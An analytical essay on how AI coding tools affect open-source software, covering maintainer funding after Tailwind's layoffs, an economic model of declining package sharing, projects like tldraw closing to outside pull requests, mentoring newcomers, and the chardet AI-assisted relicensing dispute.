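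*Gift economies in the development of open source software*, an anthropological response to Raymond, argues against his comparison of open source to a bazaar. Supply and demand affect prices in a real bazaar, while information travels differently in a gift economy. A price would warn buyers and sellers that reviewing time had become scarce. Without one, someone who sends a patch to an overworked project may find out only when nobody answers.

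Paola (2026), in *What happens to a gift economy when the gift gets cheap?*, suggests that AI has changed which gifts people value. In Paola's view, a gift earns status only if the giver had to give something up for it. Copies of code have been free for decades, but writing it took skill and hours. Now a model can produce in an afternoon what used to take a week, so status should move to people who know which version is right, or who promise to keep a program working next year.

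Raymond describes programmers as giving away time and energy, but for him a poor gift is one that copies what already exists or that nobody else can use. A quick fix for a real fault is still useful. Paola's account better explains why a maintainer might resent a worthless patch more if it took a minute to make than if a beginner spent a week on it. It also suggests better ways to give back, such as carefully testing someone else's pull request, which saves the maintainer time. DataFusion already prioritizes pull requests that another contributor has approved.

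### The case against AI companies

The charge of extraction has four premises:

1. People published code in the expectation that those who gained from it would help, in some form, to keep open source going.
2. AI companies gained a great deal by training on the code and its documentation.
3. The companies have given little back.
4. Their products also reduce what other users give back, such as attention, bug reports and purchases.

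The first three premises amount to a complaint about fairness, but they don't show that anything is running out. The essay's comparison with the United Fruit Company is weak here because exporting bananas leaves fewer for other people, while anyone can still download Tailwind after a model has been trained on it. People's ability or willingness to maintain the code could run out, but that claim depends on the fourth premise.

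On Hacker News, the user TeMPOraL rejects the complaint about fairness, arguing that people who publish code to be helpful should regard training LLMs on it as a success, because it makes the code helpful to more people. TeMPOraL thinks training is a problem only for those who want money or personal reputation, and that they are "abusing open source" to get it. The argument about helpfulness is a strong reply to anyone who says they gave their code away with no conditions. The charge of abuse would condemn much of the open-source movement, since Raymond and Ghosh both put reputation at the centre of their explanations in 1998, and projects have paid staff too. The user jcattle mentions curl, the mapping program QGIS and the Linux Foundation, which by jcattle's figures took in almost $300 million in 2024.

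Another user, johnnyanmac, objects instead that a person may write free software to empower people and then see it help an industry that wants to do without their labour. That is a good reason to feel betrayed. But open-source licences allow uses the author dislikes, so anyone who wants to choose who can use their software needs a different licence.

A second reply is that companies have always taken open-source code without giving anything back. The user fc417fc802 sees no problem in this, because it doesn't usually detract from what people have already published, and authors can choose a licence to prevent it when it does. fc417fc802 adds that if LLMs become good enough to reproduce any program from a description, they will have achieved what the free software movement always wanted. The historical claim is right. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*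 that developers capture about a thousandth of the value users receive. By that measure, nearly every user gives back very little, and AI companies are not unusual.

Using open-source code without giving back can discourage people from publishing more, even though existing code stays available. A user called nz largely stopped publishing code around 2018, and complains that Amazon sold hosted versions of open-source projects without contributing to them, though one person's decision is thin evidence. Changing a project's licence afterwards does little to help, because people can still use earlier copies under the old licence.

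The commenters also disagreed about whether code needs maintenance. cluckindan predicted that AI would take away a library's paying customers, that the company behind it would fail, and that models would keep recommending the abandoned library. TeMPOraL answered that software doesn't decay and that a library shouldn't need a company. But even unchanged code can be affected when browsers and other programs change, and people discover security holes. How much this matters depends on the software. An old copy of Tailwind would probably style an existing page for years, whereas the vulnerability report that spf13 found in Afero's backlog needed a person to deal with it.

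So training can be permitted, even welcome, and still take away the income that paid for upkeep. jcattle makes much the same point, writing that "both can be true". Wathan's complaint was also about income. In the comment Willison quotes, Wathan says there is "just no correlation" between making Tailwind easier to use and making its development sustainable.

### A model in which open source shrinks

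Koren and colleagues turn this concern into an economic model. A fixed number of users each choose one package from those that developers have shared. Better packages attract more users, but weaker ones attract some too because users' needs differ. Each user then either works with the package directly, reading its documentation and perhaps discovering what its author sells, or has an AI agent work with it instead. The second option is commonly called vibe coding, which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI build it.

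Developers put work into a package before they know how good it will be. They then decide whether to share it, which takes further work on packaging, documentation and maintenance. They share it only if the reward from users, which can be money, reputation or a better job, makes up for that further work. Developers also use existing packages to build new ones, so a larger supply of good software makes the next package easier to write.

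Vibe coding makes software easier to use and build on, which encourages new projects, but it also takes users away from the places where developers earn their reward. In the paper's "traditional business model", an AI-assisted user earns the developer no reward. If a share *v* of users go through AI, the average reward per user falls to 1 − *v* of what it was.

With the paper's preferred values, the number of shared packages is proportional to *π*/2*τ*, where *π* is the average reward per user and *τ* is the cost of sharing a package. Halving the reward therefore halves the number of packages. The 2 appears because the average shared package earns twice what it costs to share, while the weakest only breaks even.

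The paper's main example has 70% of users going through AI, which in the model happens when AI makes a package about a third more productive to use. The cost of developing software falls by about 12%, but the reward falls by 70%. The paper's formulas then give these results, compared with a world without vibe coding:

| | Only developers use AI | 70% of users also go through AI |
|---|---|---|
| Packages developed | +16% | −74% |
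| Packages shared | No change | −70% |
| Average quality of shared packages | +5% | −5% |
| Value to users | +5% | −36% |

In the left-hand column, developers work faster and still have all their direct users, so AI does no harm. The harm begins when users stop visiting. The number of packages then falls, which makes new ones harder to build and adds to the decline.

Users end up worse off only if they switch between direct and AI-assisted use more readily than between packages. If they switched between packages more readily, there would still be fewer shared packages, but the gain from AI would outweigh the loss of choice. Koren and colleagues have reason to expect the first case, since asking an agent to use a library is a smaller change than replacing the library.

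They also calculate that, at 70% vibe coding, developers could lose about 11% of their reward without fewer of them starting projects. To stay within that limit, AI-assisted users would have to bring in at least 84% as much as direct users. If AI-assisted users brought in nothing, at least 84% of the reward would have to come from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants or company licences. Even then, the number of shared packages would fall by about 11%, because it is proportional to the reward.

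### What the model assumes

The title's prediction depends heavily on the assumption that AI-assisted users are worth nothing to developers. That may be nearly true for a business that advertises through its documentation, but it is wrong for a maintainer whose employer needs the software. Koren and colleagues consider other sources of income and say that company and foundation funding falls well short of 84% in many parts of open source. They give little evidence of how much of maintainers' income comes from each source. The closest figure, that large enterprises accounted for more than 69% of the open-source services market in 2022, measures what customers bought rather than what maintainers received.

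Developers in the model also share code only when users reward them for it. People who publish a tool they wrote for themselves, or who do it for fun, as Needham did at first, would keep sharing even with fewer visitors. Paola counters that Raymond's programmers could be generous because they had secure jobs. If AI makes programmers poorer, hobbyists may give away less, even though they never earned anything from their projects. Paola admits that nobody yet knows whether they will.

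The model also simplifies by assuming a fixed number of users. AI lets people who can't program build websites, and AI models often choose Tailwind for them. One Hacker News commenter complained that AI models add Tailwind's labels to projects that don't use it. If 70% of users go through AI, the total number of users would have to more than triple to leave as many direct users as before. Growth may not be enough, since visits to Tailwind's documentation fell despite it. But lost visits can't be the whole reason Tailwind's revenue fell. The model leaves out the other likely cause, which is that AI can make what Tailwind's paid product provides.

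The most important omission may be that AI doesn't change *τ*, the cost of sharing a package. That cost includes maintenance, and agents can already do some of it. If they cut it by 70%, there would be as many shared packages as before, despite the lost reward. The user dudeinhawaii expects something like this, with enthusiasts paying trivial sums for AI to help them maintain libraries out of passion or ego. (The paper's text says that a higher sharing cost leads to more projects, but its own formula gives the opposite.)

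LLM-generated pull requests push *τ* in the opposite direction. The model can't be used to measure this effect directly, because each package has a single developer and nobody else submits changes. But if reviewing worthless pull requests raised the cost of maintaining a package by 25%, the formula would give 20% fewer shared packages, even if nobody's income had fallen. This connects the essay's two charges, since AI companies may be reducing what maintainers earn from a project while contributors add to its maintenance costs.

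The model also treats every direct contact with a user as a benefit, but maintainers with a full queue would disagree. Koren and colleagues mention slop as an example of the low-quality projects that their model predicts people will write but not share. Their evidence, however, is the false security reports sent to curl, which take up maintainers' time in a way that unshared projects don't.

Koren and colleagues take their estimate of how easily users switch packages from research on video games between 1994 and 2002. The 70% is an illustration, and the best measurement they cite is that AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions by American contributors at the end of 2024. That share must be higher by now, but a programmer whose agent writes the code may still read the manual. The best evidence that AI keeps people away comes from del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which they also cite. Activity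 on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites whose users had little access to it. This drop supports the mechanism but doesn't measure how much maintainers lost.

### What Tailwind got back

Companies offered money within a day of Wathan's disclosure. PPC Land's *tech giants rush to sponsor tailwind css after devastating layoffs* names Vercel, Gumroad, Google AI Studio, Lovable and Macroscope as having publicly committed to sponsorship on 8 January 2026. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, wrote that "we as a community and industry owe @adamwathan and team a lot". The MIT licence creates no such debt, so Rauch was appealing to the unwritten custom of giving back.

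At least two of the five sponsors, Google AI Studio and Lovable, offer AI tools for building software, so some of the money came from the industry that Wathan had blamed. This counts against the claim that AI companies return nothing, but the list of sponsors doesn't give amounts, so it can't show whether they return enough. Smaller projects may not attract similar support, because Tailwind was already one of the most widely used tools on the web and the offers came after its founder's account of the layoffs had spread widely online. On Hacker News, port11 observed that very few of the businesses using Tailwind had ever considered donating or buying anything.

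Despite its sponsors' support, Tailwind Labs gave up its independence, announcing on 9 September that it was joining Shopify. BetaKit, which says its majority owner is the family office of two former Shopify leaders, reports that the companies did not disclose the financial terms. Shopify was one of the first large companies to build with Tailwind, and Wathan calls the framework a "load-bearing" part of its systems. He writes that he had always wanted to develop Tailwind as part of work on a real product, where his team would face the same problems as its users. Tailwind Labs is no longer trying to grow a business around the framework, but existing customers keep access to what they bought.

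So a major beneficiary now pays for the upkeep. In the model's terms, almost none of Tailwind's support now depends on how people use it, and a developer who never opens the documentation no longer costs the team a possible sale. Wathan's old reason for refusing the llms.txt file mostly no longer applies. Everyone else still gets the framework free, which is how Ghosh's pot should work. But the arrangement depends on one company. Shopify has promised support, but if it loses interest, the MIT licence lets others continue with the code without guaranteeing that anyone will pay them.

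One rescue is not enough to show that the system works, though it fits the essay's forecast of more corporate control. Most projects would find the rescue hard to copy, because few have a large company that depends on them and wants to employ the whole team.

### Free tools and shared revenue

AI companies also give maintainers free use of their products. When GitHub put its coding assistant Copilot on sale in 2022, it made the tool free for maintainers of popular open-source projects. In April 2025 OpenAI announced a $1 million fund for open-source projects, which it would pay out as credits for its own models. Such help is worth most to a maintainer who would have bought the tool anyway. It can save time on upkeep, but it isn't income, and it costs the company less than its list price. It is also partly marketing, because it brings the company users.

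Free help can also create work, as curl's maintainers found when Anthropic's scanning service sent them 45 reports at once. For them, this was much like getting a batch of unusually good pull requests from a stranger. A company that wanted to give back to the projects it uses could send tested fixes with its findings, or pay someone the project trusts to sort through them.

Other companies mostly give labour. The 2024 Open Source Software Funding Survey, which Koren and colleagues cite, estimated that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as employees' working time. Much of that presumably goes to software the employers need, so a small library with no corporate sponsor may receive none of it.

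Koren and colleagues propose a more regular arrangement, a "Spotify for open source". AI coding tools can record which packages they load, so the companies that run them could share subscription revenue with maintainers in proportion to use. This would directly replace the lost reward without requiring users to visit a website. They say the technology largely exists, but AI companies would have to coordinate. Dividing the money would also be difficult because a package can depend on dozens of others, and paying for each installation would give people a reason to fake them.

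Payment by use would probably suit Cobra, which so many developers include in their programs without thinking about it. Someone would still have to review the project's open pull requests, but the money might let spf13 spend working hours on them.

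## Volunteer contribution: whether projects still need outside code and newcomers

Money can buy some of a maintainer's time, but maintainers also change jobs, fall ill and lose interest, and a project needs other people who know its code to continue without them. Projects have usually recruited those people from among strangers who sent patches. A project that stops taking patches may therefore save time now but run short of maintainers later.

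### Betting on the contributor

Even without AI, maintainers can often make a change with less effort than it takes to get a contributor's version ready to merge, Cro (2026) writes in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*. Cro works for the Zig Software Foundation, which develops the programming language Zig and tries to help newcomers finish imperfect pull requests anyway. Cro compares this to the poker saying that you play the person, not the cards: "you bet on the contributor, not on the contents of their first PR." Most of what a contributor brings comes later, once they know the code and the maintainers trust them.

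Some of the newcomers Zig's maintainers helped have become very valuable contributors. Ryan Liptak's work lets Zig programs have their own icons on Windows, and Cro wouldn't know how to measure the value of Frank Denis's work on the cryptography library. But these are the successes, and Cro doesn't say how many newcomers took the maintainers' help and disappeared, so the examples can't show whether helping newcomers was worthwhile on average.

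Mentoring newcomers saves maintainers time only if enough of them stay. Suppose, for illustration, that helping a newcomer finish a patch takes a maintainer three hours longer than writing it alone, and that one newcomer in fifty becomes a regular contributor. Maintainers then spend an extra 150 hours to gain one regular contributor. If that person saves them five hours a week, they recover the time in 30 weeks. If AI triples the number of newcomers but not the number who stay, the figures rise to 450 hours and 90 weeks. Mentoring is even less worthwhile if an agent could do the regular contributor's work.

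The *AI Contributions Policy Proposal* for Blender, the 3D graphics program, similarly argues that there is value in educating new developers even when the reviewer could have made the change faster, with or without AI. Reviewers therefore need to know whether they are working with a human, so they can decide when to make that effort.

### From user to maintainer

Researchers usually picture joining a project as moving inward through the layers of an onion. In the version that Afroz and colleagues use, people start as passive users, become active users, then send patches, and a few become core developers. *Classifying Developers into Core and Peripheral* (2016) traces the model to Nakakoji and colleagues, who distinguished eight roles.

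*CROSS* (2024) objects that the model describes a community at one moment better than it describes anyone's career. *Exploring the Impact of Socio-Technical Core-Periphery Structures in Open Source Software Development* (2010) cites a study of GNOME, a desktop for Linux, in which most developers had committed a change before they posted a bug report, so people don't always pass through the layers in order. The same review uses the image editor GIMP to explain why the core needs newcomers. If nobody new wanted to become a core developer, work on GIMP would stop when the existing ones left.

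Few contributors reach a project's core. Ouf, Mohamed and Guizani (2026), in *Do Good, Stay Longer?*, studied 92,721 contributors to 375 projects and found that 8,812, about one in ten, entered the core after a project's first 12 weeks. They define the core as the smallest group of people who together made 80% of the commits, and recalculate it every week. This is a looser standard than being a maintainer, since someone can write a lot of code without having the right to merge other people's.

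Contributors who started slowly and then became more active reached the core in about 21 weeks, while those who were most active at the start took 51 to 60. Ouf and colleagues advise newcomers to get to know a project before contributing heavily. However, the result may partly reflect how the core is measured, because a person enters it by making a lot of commits.

Projects try to make it easier to start by labelling simple tasks "good first issue" and leaving them for beginners, as Shambaugh did at matplotlib. Robles and German (2026) point out in *Open Source Stewardship Communities* that during review, contributors learn the project's conventions and design from the reviewer, who can also judge their technical sense and how they respond to criticism.

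Reviewers could tell from a beginner's mistakes what they needed to explain. Afroz and colleagues quote a mentor who used to see from a patch what had confused its author and which design decisions had been difficult. "Now these gaps are smeared by LLM," the mentor writes. Another had enjoyed reviewing first attempts, including their mistakes, as a genuine effort to learn, and now feels like an unpaid checker of robots' code.

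### How tldraw closed to outside code

tldraw is a toolkit for building whiteboards and other drawing apps, and products from Google and Shopify use it. Anyone can read the source code, but tldraw requires a licence key for use in a finished product, so it isn't open source in the strict sense. It did accept outside code until 15 January 2026, when its founder, Steve Ruiz, announced that the project would start closing outside pull requests automatically. The announcement, which Open Source Ready quotes, said that some of the AI-generated requests were formally correct, but that most misunderstood the code or lacked context, and that their authors rarely followed up.

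Two days later, Ruiz (2026) gave a longer account in *Stay away from my trash!*. The pull requests were submitted as fixes for reported issues, looked good and passed the tests, and tldraw had begun merging some of them. Then he noticed that the submitters almost always ignored the project's template. Some abandoned large requests because they had never signed the contributor agreement. Their commits were too close together, and their profiles showed dozens of requests to dozens of projects. Other requests were odd because they ignored code that tldraw already had for the purpose. Once or twice Ruiz used Claude to clean one up, but thought it would have been easier to generate the change himself.

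Later pull requests were better formed but even more misguided. They tried to fix bugs that didn't exist or solve problems tldraw didn't have. Each one linked to an issue, and Ruiz looked at the issues and found that one of his own AI scripts had written them.

Ruiz had set up a command for filing issues. When he found a bug or had an idea, he typed a line or two, and Claude investigated, wrote up the problem and added a probable cause or a suggested design. This often worked well. But if the note was too vague or the problem too complex, Claude would describe an imaginary bug or propose a useless solution. Until Ruiz closed or rewrote the issue, it looked like a serious, well-researched report. A contributor's agent would treat it as accurate and write a patch, which Ruiz then had to review.

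Ruiz's old notes were just as poor, but they said things like "fix bug in sidebar", and nobody would have spent an evening on one. The script did little harm as long as he read its output before anyone acted on it. Contributors acted without that check, and Ruiz says they couldn't have done it for him because it meant deciding whether the issue made sense for tldraw. He says he accidentally invited pointless contributions, so tldraw caused part of its own problem. A project could fix that part by keeping AI-written issues private until a maintainer has checked them.

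### Whether outside code is worth less than nothing

Ruiz uses AI tools, expects his staff to, and doesn't object to AI-written code, which he had already accepted from outsiders. But he asks why a project should want a stranger's code at all when writing it is the easy part. If bad patches are almost impossible to tell from good ones, maintainers have to review each one fully. Outsiders can use an issue to share whatever they know that the maintainers don't, such as where the software doesn't work for them. He concludes that outside code is probably worth less than zero, and that projects should limit outsiders to "reporting, discussion, perspective, and care".

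There is good evidence that maintainers can now produce code with little effort. The AI newsletter Latent Space reports that four weeks after Vercel set up its own agents for its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI apps, the agents were writing 25 to 35% of the pull requests it merged. Vercel's engineers trust agents they tuned themselves more than those that contributors run. But if Cro is right, maintainers could often do better than an outsider's patch even before they had agents, and they accepted outside patches anyway. Being able to produce code easily makes outside patches less useful, but it doesn't explain why they would now do harm.

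The harm comes from the time it takes to sort pull requests, which Ruiz overstates. Maintainers can decide what to read first by checking whether a contributor has signed the agreement, followed the template or opened dozens of requests elsewhere, though none of these signs proves that a patch is bad. Some outside code can be worth having even if outside code does harm on average. Suppose ten requests take five hours to review and save four hours of work, so the project loses an hour. If two of them come from people the maintainers know, and those two take one hour to review and save three, the project gains two hours by reading them and refusing the rest. A rule against all outside code is simple to apply, but it gives up that gain.

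His claim that discussion can replace code is strongest for design questions, and he illustrates it with one of his first big contributions. He sent a patch to add more kinds of arrowhead to Excalidraw, another drawing tool. The maintainers closed it and asked him to discuss the problem first. Over several rounds, they worked out how users should choose an arrowhead and which parts of the interface had to change. By then, he says, the final code was almost a formality. With AI he would have made more prototypes, but the discussion would have taken the same sustained attention.

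For an ordinary bug, a tested fix may be the clearest description of what is wrong. Maintainers also have to sort good issues from bad ones, since a model can write a false issue as easily as a bad patch, as happened with Ruiz's own script. Robles and German add that users lose some influence. Someone who needed a feature that no maintainer cared about could once improve its chances by building it. In a closed project, they have to persuade the maintainers to devote attention and agents to it.

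Ruiz doesn't consider that outside contributors may become maintainers. This omission matters less for tldraw, whose company can hire people, than for a project run by volunteers. The maintainer of pi-mono, who was the only person able to merge its code, read the essay and thought its argument might make sense for established projects. In a work log published on Traces, the maintainer says new projects need outside code because it helps identify people who can be trusted to share the work.

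Fred Schott, who created the web framework Astro, has gone nearly as far as Ruiz with a newer project, Flue, which closes every outside pull request and turns it into an issue or a discussion. But he told Latent Space that the problem with this approach is that if a project keeps narrowing, nobody is left to run it when its maintainers go on holiday. Latent Space suggests that people could earn trust by taking part in discussions instead. They could show good judgement there, as Ruiz did at Excalidraw, but discussion is weaker evidence of whether someone will come back and repair their own code after it breaks, which Zig expects of the people it comes to trust.

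tldraw remains closed. tldraw's *Contributing* page asks people to report bugs and request features on GitHub or in its chat group, and invites them to link to a copy of the code with their changes if an example would help. So outside code can still reach the maintainers, but they have no obligation to review it for merging. In January Ruiz had presented the closure as lasting at least until GitHub gave projects better control over who could contribute. GitHub began adding such controls in February. Five months after the announcement he restated the policy, this time citing the team's greater use of discussion and agents, changes in how people contribute, and code security. Better controls alone would therefore probably not reopen it.

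### SwiftTerm's users start sending fixes

Ten months after Ruiz's essay, de Icaza described almost the opposite experience with SwiftTerm, a terminal library for which he estimates that about 80% of pull requests involve AI. The early AI fixes he saw weren't worth merging because they hid symptoms without fixing the underlying bug. He found most of them by browsing other people's copies of the code, not through pull requests. In one copy, somebody had apparently run an agent on all of his open issues. De Icaza treated this outside code as a kind of bug report, much as tldraw does now, using it to see what users were struggling with and then writing proper fixes himself.

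Over the following year the fixes improved until most were roughly right, and more users began to send them. Maintainers have long answered complaints with "patches welcome", knowing that hardly anyone would learn an unfamiliar codebase to write one. De Icaza used to get a steady stream of bug reports and fixed the bugs when he had the time and patience. Now many of those users send detailed pull requests, and he is grateful for them. Even when the code needs more work, he has a concrete starting point and evidence that somebody ran into the problem.

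The patches still tend to take the shortest way to a passing test. Before reading a patch line by line, de Icaza runs review tools from two AI companies on it, which find design flaws and side effects that would take him hours to trace. He passes the findings to the contributor, or finishes an important fix himself if the contributor stops responding. He pays for the tools because casual contributors may not be able to afford the best models.

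De Icaza says every pull request represents a real problem that somebody ran into while using the software. That may hold for SwiftTerm, but it was false at tldraw, where people sent fixes for bugs that Claude had made up. Several differences between the projects could explain this. A terminal library is a specialised component, so the people who send patches have probably built something with it, while tldraw has nearly 49,000 stars on GitHub and attracted people who were sending pull requests everywhere. A terminal also has to conform to established standards, which an agent can look up, whereas many changes to a drawing tool are matters of taste. De Icaza mentions only occasional trouble with people who paste his comments into a chatbot, so he may never have had to deal with large numbers of LLM-generated pull requests.

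Ruiz was also describing earlier agents than de Icaza was, those of late 2025 rather than late 2026, so some of the patches that tldraw rejected would presumably be better today. But a better model wouldn't have detected that Ruiz had never checked his own issues.

SwiftTerm is a good counterexample to the claim that outside code is worth less than nothing, but it isn't evidence that AI brings in new maintainers. De Icaza sees a chance to coach contributors in using AI tools well. He doesn't say that any of them has taken responsibility for the library, though, and he still decides what goes in.

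### What mentors say they have lost

Google Summer of Code pays newcomers a stipend to work on an open-source project under a mentor. It has involved more than 1,000 organisations since 2005, and some graduates return as mentors. For *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) read the mentors' private mailing list and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators in June and July 2026.

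These mentors say that completing a "good first issue" no longer shows what an applicant can do. One picked an applicant whose proposal looked correct, then found that the person couldn't use Git, the standard tool for managing changes to code. Another received proposals that still contained the chatbot's introductory line. One organisation used to sort applicants by giving them tasks of varying difficulty, but now has to meet more of them in person.

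The problem continues after selection. One mentor asked contributors why they had made a change and got an AI-generated answer. A student told the same mentor that they would send no more pull requests until their AI allowance renewed. Another mentor remembers debugging with a contributor as hard mental work that taught them both. Students who hand the debugging to a model miss that practice, and mentors spend more time checking code and enforcing AI rules. One organisation left the programme because it couldn't cope with the extra work.

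Some mentors also described benefits from AI. One thought students who used it asked more nuanced questions, and another said that AI transcripts and summaries had made the job manageable. Asking contributors to explain their code can help mentors check the work and teach at the same time. When one mentor suspects AI use, they ask "How did you check it?" without making an accusation.

The study interviewed no students, so it gives only the mentors' side. Afroz and colleagues heard similar complaints, including that several groups within the Python organisation were taking a year off because of burnout. But the two papers share authors and appear to draw on the same mailing list, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

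Maintainers outside the programme describe the same loss. The developers of Godot (2026), a free game engine, say that reviewing is tedious but was rewarding because it taught someone who might become a maintainer. They find it demoralising when their feedback goes to a machine instead. In February 2026 Rémi Verschelde, one of Godot's main maintainers, said that maintainers had to second-guess every newcomer's pull request several times a day, according to PC Gamer's *Open-source game engine Godot is drowning in 'AI slop' code contributions*.

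Lamb questions whether beginners still need this kind of teaching. He writes that open source used to help students and hobbyists learn to program but is now much less valuable for that. AI tools answer at once, while an overworked maintainer's comments take longer and probably help less. Some evidence suggests that using AI can hinder learning. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) cites a randomised study in which developers who learned an unfamiliar Python library with AI assistance later scored lower on understanding and debugging. This finding doesn't refute Lamb, because people can also ask a model to explain code.

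Lamb may well be right about programming in general. But learning Rust from a chatbot doesn't give DataFusion's maintainers a reason to trust someone with the project. If learners no longer need maintainers, they have one less reason to contribute.

### Whether fewer newcomers are becoming maintainers

To show that the route is closing, researchers would have to follow everyone who first contributed to a set of projects in a given year and count how many gained the right to merge code within a fixed time. They would then compare people who arrived before coding agents with those who arrived after, using the same follow-up period for both so that the recent group doesn't look worse only because it has had less time. Comparing projects that closed to outside code with similar ones that stayed open would help separate the effect of closure from that of AI.

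The number of newcomers who become maintainers matters more than the percentage who do. If 100 people arrive in a year and two become maintainers, the rate is 2%. If 300 arrive the next year because agents have made contributing easy, and two again become maintainers, the rate falls to 0.7%, but the project has lost only the time spent on extra reviews.

None of the studies of newcomers described here makes this comparison. Ouf and colleagues use the closest method, but they compare projects with a social mission to conventional ones, not earlier arrivals to later ones. Afroz and colleagues argue that the supply of future maintainers is eroding, but what they measured was a fall in the share of one-time contributors' pull requests that projects merge.

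The best evidence on the first step comes from Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests*. They examined 37 popular projects from July 2021 to June 2025, 30 of which used the good-first-issue label:

| | July 2022 to June 2023 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of issues labelled for beginners | 0.87% | 0.57% |
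| Share of those issues that newcomers took up | 28.9% | 27.7% |
| Share of newcomers' requests for them that projects merged | 61.9% | 42.2% |

Based on the study's breakdown by task type, these projects merged about 180 such requests in the earlier year and about 100 in the later one. Hoshikawa and colleagues waited five months before collecting the outcomes, so slow reviewing is unlikely to explain much of the fall. A change in the mix of tasks is also unlikely to explain much of it. If each type had kept its earlier merge rate, the new mix would have lowered the overall rate by only two or three percentage points.

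The link to AI is weaker, and the researchers call it anecdotal. Newcomers' descriptions became longer from January 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, which suggests some were using it to write them. Two of the projects that cut back on beginner labels, Godot and the video downloader yt-dlp, were acting against spam around the same time. But the merge rate for new features barely moved, and the overall rate had already fallen to 48.5% in the year to June 2024, before coding agents became common.

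*Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), however, reports that about 40% of each month's authors at vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running LLMs, are still new, and that the number of returning authors is growing. Both projects are in one of the fastest-growing areas of software, so they are hardly typical. The figures also cover only people whose pull requests the projects merged, and returning authors won't necessarily become maintainers.

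Robles and German warn that the consequences of closing a project to outside contributions may take years to appear, because agents can keep it productive while only one or two people know the code. A project may need fewer maintainers if agents do more of the work, but it still isn't safe without someone who can take over. The damage might stay hidden until a maintainer leaves, but the supply of newcomers should be measurable sooner. In the data from Ouf and colleagues, people who became core contributors typically did so within about a year, so anyone who first contributed in early 2025 has already had time to become one.

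## Attribution: credit, reputation and responsibility

Contributors who stay with a project also build up a public record, because the project's history keeps the name of whoever wrote each change. The anonymous essay *Will AI cannibalize open-source?* treats this recognition as one of the foundations of open source. But the word "attribution" covers three different records, and LLMs cause a different problem for each:

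| What the record shows | Where it appears | What LLMs change |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the code that a program copies | Copyright and licence notices | A model can reproduce code without its notice |
| Who submitted a change | Project histories and GitHub profiles | People can get credit for work a model did |
| Who answers for a change | A sign-off line in the change's description | People may vouch for code whose origin they can't know |

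These problems can occur separately. When a chatbot imitates Tailwind without mentioning it, no maintainer receives a pull request, and someone who pads a CV with generated patches might not infringe anyone's copyright.

### Crediting the authors a model learned from

According to the essay, unattributed AI output takes away the "career and funding flywheel" of open source, in which developers credited for useful code gain users, job offers and sponsors, which support more code.

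Licences protect much less than that. The MIT licence requires anyone who distributes copies or "substantial portions" of a program to include its copyright notice and the licence text. Companies often do this on an "About" page that few customers read. The LGPL, a version of the GPL written mainly for libraries, also requires anyone who distributes a modified library to release it under the same licence, a kind of condition called copyleft.

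Both licences depend on copyright, which protects the way somebody wrote a program but not the idea behind it or what it does. If a model prints a long passage of someone's code almost word for word, anyone who distributes the passage needs to include the notice. If the model has learned from thousands of projects how to write short CSS labels and produces new ones, anyone who distributes those probably doesn't need to include one. Much output falls between these cases, and users usually can't tell which kind they have because the model's output comes without any notice.

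Programmers copied each other without credit before LLMs existed. In kevlened's Hacker News thread, the user nz recalls a project that copied a distinctive piece of code from another project, in breach of that project's licence, and colleagues who shrugged when nz asked about it. nz says LLMs make such copying undetectable and possible on a large scale. Software can find verbatim copies, so "undetectable" is too strong for those, but someone first has to suspect a copy and know what to compare it with.

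Even full compliance with licences would not have saved Tailwind's business, because Wathan found his customers through the framework's documentation. An agent that adds Tailwind to a website installs it under the name Tailwind, but neither that name nor a copyright notice leads people to the documentation.

The essay's claim is more convincing when a model replaces a small library. A programmer who would once have installed the library asks a model for twenty lines of code instead. The library loses a user and a mention in the program's list of components, but no licence requires credit unless those twenty lines copy the original. The essay doesn't estimate how often this happens.

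### A rewrite that changed the licence

In March 2026, programmers argued over whether an AI could rewrite a copyleft library to free it from its licence. The library, chardet, guesses which character encoding a text file uses. Mark Pilgrim adapted it from Mozilla's code and released it in 2006 under the LGPL. He left public life online in 2011, when, according to *The Chardet Controversy*, his websites began returning the error code for permanently removed pages. Dan Blanchard has made every release since July 2012.

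Blanchard had long wanted to change the licence, which kept chardet out of Python's standard library. According to Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, Blanchard said in 2021 that he had no way to do it. To change its licence, a project usually needs the consent of everyone who has contributed code, and *Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite* (2026) calls getting that consent nearly impossible for old projects.

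Blanchard then had Claude rewrite the library from scratch. chardet's *Changelog* (2026) dates version 7.0.0 to 2 March and describes it as a ground-up rewrite under the MIT licence that can directly replace earlier versions. It also lists improvements unrelated to the licence, such as running 41 times faster than the previous version. Pilgrim reappeared two days later to object. He thanked the maintainers for their work but said they had no right to relicense the library, because they knew the original code too well and using a "fancy code generator" gave them no additional rights.

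Companies that want to imitate a program lawfully have traditionally used a "clean room". One team writes a specification of the program, and a second team that has never seen the original code builds a new program from the specification. Compaq copied the basic software of IBM's personal computer this way in 1982. Blanchard, who had worked on chardet for over a decade, admitted that his rewrite had no such separation. He argued that a clean room is only a means of producing independent code, and that he could show independence by measuring the result.

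Willison (2026) reports in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* that a plagiarism checker found at most 1.29% similarity between chardet 7.0.0 and the release before it, while other releases were mostly 80 to 93% similar. Blanchard had started in an empty folder and told Claude not to base anything on code under the GPL or LGPL. But the project's plan shows that Claude looked at one old file, which lists character sets and their properties. Claude was also very likely trained on chardet.

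A low similarity score doesn't prove independence. Corbet points out that a translation of chardet into Lisp would also look very different, yet most people would say it derived from the original. But Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the LGPL's third version, saw no basis for requiring the new release to use the LGPL, noting that nobody had identified any copyrightable material from earlier versions in it. He added that he probably wouldn't have chosen the MIT licence himself.

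Fontana has the stronger argument on this evidence. Someone can know a program well without copying it, and a list of character sets consists mostly of facts. But his opinion was informal, and the dispute had not gone to court. Corbet expected the new licence to stand unless Pilgrim hired lawyers, which would be expensive and might not work.

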